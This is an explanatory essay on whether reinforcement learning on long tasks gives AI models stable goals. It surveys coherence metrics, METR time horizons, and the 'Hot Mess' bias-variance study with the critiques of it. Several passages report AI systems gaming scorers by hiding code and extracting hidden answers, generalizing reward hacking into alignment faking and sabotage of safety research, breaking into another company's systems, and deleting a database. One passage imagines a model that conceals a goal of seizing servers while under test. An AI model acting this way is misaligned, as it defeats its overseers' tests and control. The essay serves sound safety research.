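Some preferences might help with nearly all long tasks. A network trained on thousands of them probably doesn't learn a separate method for each, because it can reuse general skills such as breaking a task into steps, finding a way around an obstacle and getting access to something it needs. If the model learns to treat every interruption as an obstacle, it will carry that habit into each new task, whatever the prompt asks for. Training on more varied tasks could make this more likely, because those tasks would have little in common except the need for things like time, computing power, permissions and a passing score.

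But a general planner can work toward goals that someone else gives it, just as route-finding software plans a trip to any address without preferring one. Training also reinforces gathering resources only where this raised the score. If a task already supplies everything the agent needs, looking for more wastes steps. An agent may learn to disable timers if doing so gains it an extra hour, but it can't learn this from a task where the timer is out of reach. So whether shared skills bring dangerous habits with them depends on what the training tasks allow and penalize, not just on how long they are.

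The score is a better candidate for a stable goal, because every training task ends in one, whatever the request was. A model that works out how the checker assigns scores and aims for a high one can do as well as a model that aims to fulfil the request, and better when the checker's criteria differ from the request. Unlike a preference for one payment provider, aiming for the score helps with both halves of the training tasks. Christiano expected competent systems to acquire a drive toward reward, or toward something that reliably accompanies it.

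Still, training on a score can shape a model without making it aim for that score. The formula makes successful actions more probable, so the result could be a large collection of habits that used to get high scores, without any representation of the score. A model that aims for the score would probably behave differently when it has good reason to think nobody is checking, and look for a checker when it starts an unfamiliar task. If the model has only habits, it would probably keep doing what worked before, even where that no longer raises the score.

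### Coherence in a simulated taxi

Researchers can study part of this in small simulated worlds, where they know exactly what reward each agent was trained on. One way to produce a policy is to pick a reward function at random and then pick a policy that is optimal for it. Another is to pick an action at random for each situation. *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments* proposes calling a policy coherent if it is much more likely to have been produced the first way. An agent that drives in circles would usually score badly, because few reward functions make that the best thing to do.

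In a follow-up, Xu (2024), in *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, compared two groups of trained agents in a simulated world where a taxi has to collect a passenger and deliver them to the right place. One group of 50 had learned from random rewards attached only to final states. The other 50 had learned from random rewards attached to every move. The idea is that an agent that cares about a few end results looks more goal-directed than one with small likes and dislikes about each turn. Xu then trained a neural network as a classifier, to tell the two groups apart from their behaviour. If it gives a policy the probability p of belonging to the first group, the policy's coherence is

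p / (1 − p)

so a probability of 0.8 gives a coherence of 4.

The classifiers' ratings of new policies matched Xu's expectations. The test cases included agents that had learned the real taxi job almost perfectly, agents that also searched ahead before moving, and copies of the good agents that got stuck in loops because Xu had changed 70 to 80 of their actions.

Xu also tracked the rating as agents trained on the real job, which gives 20 points for a correct delivery and subtracts 10 for an illegal pickup or drop-off and 1 for any other move. As expected, agents looked more like the group with rewards for final states as they trained, up to roughly 10,000 attempts. After that, the rating declined. Xu attributes the decline to the classifier, which had learned from agents with only 1,000 attempts each and was unreliable on agents trained for much longer. This is more plausible than a real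 loss of coherence, since agents with 20,000 attempts did the job almost perfectly. But as Xu acknowledges, it also means that the classifier may have been detecting something other than coherence.

The taxi agent does one job in one small environment, so the experiment can't show whether training produces goals that hold across contexts. Xu hoped to apply the method to language models before and after training on human preferences, but the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and the classifier would need a different design. Xu guessed that training on human preferences makes models more coherent than training on text prediction and sample conversations does, but less goal-directed than training with rare rewards would. If Xu is right, reinforcement learning on long tasks should make models more goal-directed than training on human preferences does, because a single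 score at the end of a long rollout is a rare reward.

### How long a task can models finish?

The best-known measurements of language models on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which a statistical fit predicts the model will succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, so a model with a one-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a one-hour task. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter, and estimates both from more than a hundred software tasks.

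METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision, gives 50% horizons of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It estimates a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with more than six months since 2019. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 earlier models, and most of the new values fell within the earlier margins of error. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, it had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

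*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The faster growth came while developers were expanding reinforcement learning. The post predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. A company can multiply a small training budget several times, but it can't keep doing so once training uses much of its computing power. The timing is only circumstantial evidence for the mechanism, because developers were also changing their models in other ways.

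The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. METR's original analysis treats the human time for each task as known exactly, although some tasks had few or no successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and an error as large as the typical difference between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A five-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about two hours to eleven and a half. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not test.

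*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next major update, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

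This unevenness fits the policy-gradient mechanism. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where success may take months to confirm. If long training runs made a model generally better at pursuing any goal it was given, we might expect the gains to be more even. But weak judgment could also come from missing knowledge, and a model can persistently pursue a bad research idea.

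Agents succeed less often on real work than their results on software tasks might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models efficiently. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the extrapolations from METR's chart. He says the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict. He attributes the gap to the need to score benchmark tasks mechanically, which favours tidy problems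 over messy ones.

A model's time horizon depends on both persistence and skill. A model can fail a six-hour task because it lost track of the goal or because it couldn't understand a database it needed to use. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues try to separate the two with simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability, abilities they think models develop before they succeed at long tasks. Scores on an adaptability test borrowed from developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. These correlations don't show that persistence causes success, since a better model will tend to do better on every test. But developers could run such tests before and after a round of reinforcement learning to see whether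 persistence itself had increased.

### Consistency before and after training

The cleanest evidence would come from testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with nothing else changed. Andrews cites one such comparison, which measured the consistency of a model's beliefs. In 2025, Chandak and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to forecast real events, scoring its forecasts against what happened. After training, its forecasts on related questions contradicted each other less, although the training hadn't targeted consistency.

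For example, suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance of happening and, in a separate answer, a 50% chance of not happening. We score each answer by its squared error, so lower is better.

| Forecasts (happens, doesn't happen) | Total error if it happens | Total error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 50% | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 60%, 40% | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The consistent forecasts score better in both cases. A contradiction between forecasts therefore lowers the score whatever the outcome, so training on accuracy creates pressure to reduce it, even when the two questions appear in different rollouts. Coherence arguments describe this kind of pressure, but here it comes from the developers rather than a clever opponent.

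The result concerns probabilities, and goals may not behave the same way. An event either happened or it didn't, so making a model's forecasts more accurate brings them all closer to the same facts. The right payment provider for a website depends on the customer, so there is no comparable pressure on a model to favor one provider consistently. Other training methods can also make beliefs more consistent. Andrews mentions work by Qiu and colleagues, who trained models to copy the predictions of a system that follows Bayes' rule, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. The comparison therefore supports a link between training and coherent beliefs, but it doesn't show that long tasks or reinforcement learning are essential to that link.

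### When models pursue the score

Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task, bears more directly on goals. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that would reveal information about the task's secret tests. In another case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts.

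This kind of cheating takes persistence and shows up across different tasks, so it looks like a goal that the prompt didn't supply. But METR believes that the prompts in its scaffold can affect how often models cheat. If cheating depended strongly on the prompt, that would suggest the model had learned habits that only some prompts trigger, rather than a stable drive toward the score.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported an experiment on whether such habits spread. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where cheating worked. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims, pretended to share its developers' values, and sometimes sabotaged code meant for safety research. So reward hacking on one kind of task can change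 a model's behaviour in quite different situations, which the narrow reading of the mechanism wouldn't lead us to expect.

In the same experiment, when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. If the model had just learned to pursue high scores, this permission should have made little difference, because cheating earned the same reward either way. A better explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions comes to act like the sort of character who would do that, and who would also lie and sabotage. This is close to Amodei's view that training selects among humanlike personas. After ordinary training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some agentic tasks, so even the misbehaviour wasn't stable across contexts.

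In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a computer security evaluation. METR later concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. This suggests that the agents pursued the score through a long chain of actions, but we can't tell from it whether they would have cared about scoring in a task without a scorer.

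These cases are the best evidence that training can produce goals that developers didn't choose, but they are weaker evidence that a model has a single goal. To support the claim that reward is a common goal, researchers would have to find that the same model gives up other things for a better score across many tasks, prompts and roles, including tasks very different from those it was trained on.

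### Penalizing inconsistency directly

Developers could also train models for consistency directly, rather than wait for it to appear as a by-product. Andrews proposes measuring violations of the axioms and penalizing them in training. A program would generate artificial choice problems, record the model's answers and calculate how far they are from fitting any rational pattern. It would not need correct answers or human ratings, because it would compare the model's answers only with each other.

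For beliefs, the penalty is the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee for each dollar of total stakes:

L(p) = max_b min_j Σᵢ bᵢ · (1ᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to event i, bᵢ is the bettor's stake on it, and 1ᵢⱼ is 1 if the event happens in situation j and 0 otherwise. The bettor picks the stakes, and the formula uses their result in the situation where they do worst. If the forecaster gave 70% to an event and 50% to its opposite, the bettor would bet half a dollar against each and make 10 cents whatever happened, so L = 0.1. For forecasts of 60% and 40%, L = 0. By de Finetti's theorem, from the 1930s, L is zero exactly when some probability distribution fits all the answers.

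For preferences, Andrews uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat about purchases under a budget. Suppose the purchasing model from earlier has $10 a week to spend on paper and pens.

| Week | Price of paper | Price of pens | Model buys | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 paper, 4 pens | $8 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 paper, 2 pens | $8 |

Each week the model could have bought the other week's supplies and had $2 left. It therefore seems to prefer the first purchase in week 1 and the second in week 2, and no utility function that always values more supplies fits both choices. The contradiction disappears if we ignore alternatives that cost more than 80% of the budget. The penalty is the remaining 20%, a rough measure of the share of its money the model wasted. A third test checks whether a model's investments fit one set of probabilities and one utility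 function together. Andrews found no published attempt to run that test on language models.

The theorems give necessary and sufficient conditions, so if a model's answers pass one of these checks, no other test of the same answers could find a violation of that kind of rationality. New questions could still reveal one. Andrews therefore suggests having a second model search for problems on which the first is inconsistent, and asking the same question in several wordings and counting any change of answer as a violation too.

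Andrews argues that coherence doesn't determine which objective a model pursues. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance and its opposite 10% incurs no penalty for incoherence, even if the event's true chance is 60%. A purchasing model that always spends its whole budget on paper satisfies the condition in Afriat's theorem because it maximizes the amount of paper, even if the office also needs pens. A model could pass every coherence test and have a prior and utility function that, in Andrews's words, "could be terrible". Developers would still need other training to give it a good objective.

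A model can also score high on consistency without having much in the way of goals. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5, an early chat model, made budget choices in four domains. Its average efficiency score was above 0.997, where 1 means no detectable waste, and it did better than people in comparable experiments. The choices involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, which makes consistency easier. Even so, the model chose almost like a perfect utility maximizer, although it would argue either side of a policy on request.

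A penalty of this kind could make a model's preferences coherent without making them stable across contexts. If developers test consistency only within one role at a time, as Andrews recommends, the model could have one utility function as a thrifty purchasing manager and another as a lover of elegant offices without being penalized for the difference. Comparing answers across roles and penalizing every disagreement would instead push the model toward the same preferences in every role. If those preferences were bad, they would then be harder to change with a new prompt.

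## Do more capable models fail consistently or erratically?

Reinforcement learning makes a model's mistakes rarer, but the remaining mistakes can be consistent or erratic. Suppose a company asks two purchasing models to order printer paper, thirty times each in separate runs. The first orders envelopes every time. The second orders the right paper in most runs, but envelopes in one run, toner in another and 4,000 reams in a third. The first model behaves as though it had a different goal, while the second model's mistakes don't fit any goal.

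If capable systems come to maximize expected utility, we should expect them to fail consistently when they fail, by pursuing the wrong goal well. The machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the opposite.

### A survey of intelligence and coherence

Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory of intelligence holds that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. He argued that people are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they change their goals and sabotage their own plans. When language models did something unexpected, their behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and on chance, and they were almost never pursuing a clear goal in place of their instructions.

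He tested the idea on 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, including one who had also written a list, and six ranked them by coherence. Nobody did both rankings, and he didn't tell anyone his hypothesis.

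Among living creatures, institutions and machine learning models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Machine learning models were also ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. The participants largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein presented the results as suggestive rather than definitive.

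The disagreement may come from the wording, because he described coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A commenter on a later forum post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argued that the wording about utility functions and goals makes people think of something with one simple aim, which is why a thermostat can rank above Google. Whether an entity undermines itself doesn't depend on how simple its aims are. Someone who wants only one thing still undermines themselves if they keep making the same commitment and abandoning it, while a person with twenty complicated aims might pursue them all without conflict.

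The choice of entities could also have produced part of the pattern. One commenter noted that people list institutions they have heard of, and that both intelligence and coherence help an institution become well known. A famous institution that is badly organized probably has some other strength, so the two qualities could be negatively related among famous institutions even if they were unrelated among all institutions. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because people understand fewer of their actions.

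The survey therefore measures how a few researchers use the word "coherent", not how often a model would violate the axioms of expected-utility theory or how its mistakes are distributed.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues later replaced the rankings with measurements in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026). They divided models' errors into a part that stays the same between attempts and a part that varies.

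Statisticians have long divided errors in this way. Suppose a person weighs 70 kg. A scale that always reads 72 has a bias of 2 and no variance. A scale that reads 68 half the time and 72 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias, but each reading is 2 kg from the average and the variance is 4. Both scales have an average squared error of 4. In general, if y is the true value, f is one reading and E is the average over readings, then

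E[(f − y)²] = (E[f] − y)² + E[(f − E[f])²]

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. To derive the formula, we write f − y as (f − E[f]) + (E[f] − y) and square it. The cross term averages to zero because the readings' deviations from their mean cancel out.

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

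For multiple-choice questions, we can treat an answer as a list of probabilities, one for each option, and add up the squared differences from the correct list. This sum is called the Brier score. Suppose a question has two options and the first is correct, so the correct list is (1, 0). A model that always picks the second option gives (0, 1), and its error is 1² + 1² = 2. A model that picks each option half the time has an error of 0 on some attempts and 2 on the others, or 1 on average. Its average answer is (0.5, 0.5), so its squared bias is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and its variance is also 0.5.

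| Model's answers | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Right half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The last column equals the share of attempts on which the model is right. If that share is p, the error is 2(1 − p) and the variance is 2p(1 − p), so their ratio is p. A high score on a single question of this kind therefore means that the model is usually right. Hägele and colleagues say that errors are random when the score is 1, but a model that guessed at random on such a question would score 0.5.

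Two models with the same accuracy can have different error-incoherence when it is averaged over many questions. Suppose both are 50% accurate. A model that is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the other half has an error-incoherence of 0, while a model that is right half the time on every question has an error-incoherence of 0.5. Only the second model would fail on different questions if we asked them again.

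Most of the main results use a related measure based on logarithms, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalizes confident wrong answers more heavily. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 on half of its attempts and 0.1 on the other half, its error-incoherence is about 0.42 on this measure and 0.39 on the Brier score. The two measures gave qualitatively similar results in the experiments.

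### What the researchers tested

The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all available by the summer of 2025. They answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. They also attempted 500 software repair tasks from SWE-bench and answered questions such as whether they would accept being disconnected.

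The researchers collected at least 30 answers or runs for each question or task. On MMLU and GPQA, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and made three attempts with each set, so the variance includes the effect of changing the examples as well as random sampling.

The main commercial models were asked to give a probability for each option, so that they could express uncertainty without switching between answers. A model that assigns 50% to each of two options every time therefore has no variance, and all of its error counts as bias.

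For software, they looked at individual tests of the repaired program. If a test passes in 24 of 30 runs, its average result is 0.8. The squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the error-incoherence is 0.8. They stopped each run after 250 messages or one hour, so the runs were much shorter than the day-long tasks METR now uses to compare the best models.

### Longer reasoning and longer runs

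The most consistent result was that error-incoherence rose with the average length of the reasoning a model wrote for a question, and with the number of actions it took in software tasks. Bias and variance both increased with reasoning length, but variance increased faster.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between accepting and objecting to disconnection on almost every attempt. The researchers picked this example because it had one of the highest variances, so it isn't typical. For a version of these questions without fixed options, they turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how widely the lists were scattered. The scatter also increased with the length of the reasoning, with a few exceptions. Because this calculation doesn't use a correct answer, it can't show that the variation was an error.

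Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for it, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was nearly the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with more reasoning. They got the same result when they split the software runs by number of actions.

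A forum critic proposed another explanation, which is that a short chain of reasoning may plausibly support only one answer to a question, while a long chain may support several. Long attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the question, whichever model answered it. That would undermine the claim that longer reasoning makes a model less consistent. It would do less to weaken a forecast that failures on long tasks will vary, provided that real tasks also offer many plausible ways to go wrong.

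Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much a model reasons, improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model tested except Claude Sonnet 4. This also suggests that length itself doesn't cause error-incoherence. The researchers suspect that a larger budget gives models more room to backtrack and correct themselves. An unusually long attempt under a fixed budget may instead mean that the model went wrong early and never recovered.

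Another commenter called the main trend trivial, arguing that models make more mistakes on complex tasks but have no reason to become more misaligned there, so the share of error from mistakes must rise. But a mistake that a model repeats every time counts as bias, and making more mistakes doesn't necessarily raise error-incoherence. On the two-option question above, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% would reduce error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.6. So the finding that mistakes are more varied on longer tasks is not trivial, though it isn't especially surprising.

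### Larger models

The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them, and compared models of different sizes on each group. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Bias fell at a similar rate across groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions, so it made up a growing share of the remaining error there.

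| Models and task | Error-incoherence as models got larger |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, easy MMLU questions | Fell |
| Qwen3, hardest MMLU questions | Rose |
| Gemma 3, four easier groups of questions | Fell |
| Gemma 3, hardest group | Rose slightly |
| Llama 3, hardest MMLU questions | Did not rise |
| Small models trained to imitate an optimizer | Rose |

The length of the reasoning predicted error-incoherence better than the size of the model did.

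*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* accuses the paper of selective emphasis. The paper's abstract highlights that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", although in most experiments error-incoherence fell or stayed the same as models grew. The critic thought the increases for Qwen3 looked like noise. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison showed a robust increase and that only the results from existing language models were mixed. But one of those two settings is the 2023 survey, which measured opinions, and the other used small models that the researchers built for the purpose. For language models that people use, the evidence supports the weaker claim that size alone doesn't reliably make the remaining errors more consistent. The revised blog post fairly describes the relationship as inconsistent.

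### Models trained to imitate an optimizer

The researchers also trained small models to do something close to pursuing a goal. The task was to reach the lowest point of a smooth bowl in four dimensions, described by

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where b is the lowest point and the matrix A sets how steeply the bowl rises in each direction. The researchers made it 50 times as steep in the steepest direction as in the shallowest. An ordinary optimization program produced 20,000 paths down the bowl, each with 4,096 steps, and the models learned to predict the next step from the current position. They had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of language models, but they wrote out numbers one token at a time in the same way.

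Each model then took 2,048 steps by itself from 4,096 starting points. Larger models got closer to the bottom and followed the correct path for longer. Bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers concluded that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the small models missed the right point because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they were aiming for a different one. On this view, a fall in their bias shows that they became more able. A commenter defended the experiment as at least some evidence that models learn the right target before they become good at reaching targets in general.

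The objection is more convincing because every training path led to the same lowest point, so no model had a chance to learn a different goal that worked equally well in training. The variance also has a different meaning here, because it came from the different starting points. The models always chose the most likely next token, so repeated attempts from one starting point would have produced identical paths.

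Failures may be more consistent in tasks where a model could learn the wrong goal. The same commenter mentioned an agent in a platform game that was supposed to pursue a coin but learned to move right instead. It would miss the coin in much the same way each time, so its failures would be mostly bias.

### Averaging several attempts

Averaging over several attempts can reduce variance without changing the model. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as expected from theory, while bias stayed the same. For example, if bias and variance each make up half of the error for a single attempt, averaging 32 attempts leaves 1/32 of the variance and lowers error-incoherence from 0.5 to 1/33, or about 0.03.

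Averaging repeated samples works for questions but is harder for actions, which Hägele and colleagues note are often irreversible. A company can ask a model 32 times which supplier is cheapest, but it can't place 32 orders and average them. A scaffold could still generate several plans and compare them before carrying one out, which would reduce variance in the choice of plan but not in what happens afterward.

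### What the measure leaves out

Much of the criticism concerns the word "incoherence", so the paper now uses "error-incoherence". One critic compared the original usage to a mistake described in a 1976 essay on AI, in which researchers name a technical quantity after a familiar human trait, measure the quantity and then claim to have learned about the trait. Error-incoherence does not measure whether a model's preferences are coherent, whether it persists within a task or whether its goals stay stable across contexts. For example, a model could repeat the same circular preferences on every attempt and have no variance.

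One of the paper's authors conceded that the term had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author said this is different from how few errors a model makes and from whether the errors within one run fit together, neither of which the paper measured. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

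Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the blog post, which he said the team had written much more hastily than the paper, and they revised it. They had originally claimed that "scale doesn't imply supercoherence". In the revised version, Hägele and colleagues claim only that scale doesn't imply more coherent errors. They add that their method needs well-defined correct answers, which limits what it can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. In the paper's conclusion, they still make the bolder prediction that advanced systems' failures on complex tasks will probably not correspond to the pursuit of any stable goal.

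A model can also score as highly incoherent when it hardly ever goes wrong. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which gets such a score because almost all of its error is variance. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model but replied that people would still be better off with the low-error model, because when it did pursue a goal it wasn't trained for, that goal wouldn't be consistent between copies or over time.

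His reply assumes that a measurement on ordinary tasks also describes the rare cases in which a model pursues a goal of its own. Suppose a model has the goal of taking control of its company's servers but behaves well whenever it might be under test. It answers 1,000 test questions correctly except for a few random slips, so its error-incoherence is close to 1. Sohl-Dickstein argued that such a model fits the framework, because consistently producing an outcome that people don't want is a biased failure. Its failures are biased once it acts, but the tests would have recorded only the random slips.

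A wrong answer on a science test is also weak evidence about a model's goals, even if the model repeats it. A model that always picks the same wrong option most likely has a misconception. The experiments mostly compare repeated mistakes with varied ones, so treating repeated mistakes as a stand-in for a misaligned goal requires a further assumption.

The paper divides bias further in a way that helps to show where such goals could come from:

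bias = (behaviour's deviation from the training objective) + (training objective's deviation from what people intended)

Hägele and colleagues believe that the second part was negligible in their tasks, because an answer key or a set of tests defines fairly well what people want. They warn that it could come to dominate where developers specify the objective badly, since greater capability reduces variance and the first part of the bias but not the second. If developers reward a coding agent for passing tests that it can edit, a more capable agent may edit them more reliably. The researchers therefore recommend relatively more research on reward hacking. Their results are compatible with the cheating that METR and Anthropic reported, in which the training rewarded something its designers didn't want.

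Another forum writer argues that error-incoherence combines failures with different causes, and distinguishes three:

- The model loses track of something it read earlier, such as a warning not to touch a certain database.
- It never looks for information it needs, although one question or one command would have found it.
- It takes everything relevant into account and still acts badly, because its values are wrong for that situation.

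The writer suggests repeating the failed tasks with the forgotten information placed just before the decision, and then with a prompt to investigate before acting. Failures that persist after both changes would suggest a problem with the model's values. The writer expects forgetting to explain most of the rise in error-incoherence on long tasks. The proposal is useful because these causes need different remedies. However, a model with wrong values might fail the same way each time, and those failures would count as bias.

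### Does training favour one kind of error?

Hägele and colleagues explain their results by noting that a language model is a dynamical system, since each token it produces changes the state from which it produces the next. Few such systems move steadily toward a goal. Those that optimize a fixed objective have measure zero in the space of all possible dynamical systems, which roughly means that a system picked at random would almost certainly not be one of them. Small deviations also accumulate unless something corrects them.

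*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* counters that systems able to write grammatical English also have measure zero, yet developers have built them. Developers don't pick systems at random, and they are working hard to build models that solve difficult problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that nearly every interesting property is rare in this sense and takes work to produce.

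However, he distinguished making errors rarer from changing their kind. He argued that laboratories work very hard to reduce total error but make no meaningful effort to change how it divides into bias and variance. A model trained to zero error would be a perfect optimizer, perfectly aligned with its training objective. It is still unknown what kinds of errors an extremely powerful but imperfect model would make.

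He is right that nobody trains for a particular mixture of bias and variance, but reducing total error can still change it. If a model has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.18, eliminating the bias lowers the error by 0.02, while halving the variance lowers it by 0.09. Reducing variance is therefore the better way to lower error, unless it is much harder than reducing bias. Long tasks increase the benefit of reducing variance, since one lapse can ruin a run of hundreds of steps. Yet the measurements suggest that variance has been harder to reduce on difficult questions, at least in models from 2025.

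A commenter connected this to a claim common among people who worry about misalignment, that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment will. Such a system would competently pursue the wrong goals, so its failures should be consistent. Varied failures in powerful models would therefore count against the claim. The commenter considered the paper "extremely weak evidence" against it but welcomed an attempt to study the question at all.

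### Would erratic failure be safer?

Sohl-Dickstein expected erratic AI systems to cause the kind of harm that industrial accidents and misinformation do, not to overthrow governments. The blog post by Hägele and colleagues gives the example of an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. The paper cites a real case from 2025, in which an AI coding tool deleted a software company's database.

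One reason to prefer accidents is that they are less likely to come as a surprise, Sohl-Dickstein argued. A system with one slightly wrong goal may seem cooperative until its goal conflicts with what people want, while an erratic system would be visibly erratic at every stage of development. He added that people should treat it as a warning if intelligence and coherence began to rise together.

Erratic mistakes are also easier to catch. Suppose a thousand copies of an agent each have a 1% chance of trying to delete the wrong database, and a second copy reviews every deletion. If the copies err independently and the reviewer also makes a mistake 1% of the time, the expected number of wrong deletions falls from 10 to about 0.1. If all the copies share one misunderstanding about which database is out of date, they could all delete the wrong one, and the reviewer would approve every deletion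 because it shares the misunderstanding.

The main objection is that a system doesn't need to be coherent to do great harm. A commenter on the 2023 survey rewrote Sohl-Dickstein's argument from an amoeba's point of view. The argument would imply that amoebas have little to fear from humans, who are more intelligent but, by the survey's standard, less coherent. Yet people kill amoebas all the time by washing their hands or pouring bleach down a drain, often without knowing they are there. In the commenter's view, an argument for safety has to show that coherence falls fast enough to cancel the growth in power, and nobody has measured either rate.

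Sohl-Dickstein had anticipated part of this. He suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it has an effectiveness of 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% has an effectiveness of 30. The second agent is less coherent but more than three times as effective. Another commenter proposed restating the classic arguments about AI risk in terms of effectiveness instead of intelligence. The commenter argued that developers and customers select for effectiveness, because agents that can't apply their abilities coherently will struggle both to compete in the marketplace and to take over the world.

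A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* accepted that more capable systems may be less unified but still considered them extremely dangerous. The commenter's argument compares humanity to an ant colony beside something more capable than itself. People destroy ants' nests when they build roads, gardens and car parks, even though these projects are unrelated. Similarly, a more capable system would need only some opinions about how things should be to endanger humanity, not a single project that all its actions serve.

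These comparisons show that coherence isn't necessary for harm, but they understate how hard it would be for an AI system to disempower people. Unlike amoebas and ants, people can notice a threat and switch it off, so a system would have to keep working around their efforts to stop it, possibly for a long time and across many copies. A system that changed its aims every few hours would be bad at this unless it was so powerful that people had no time to respond.

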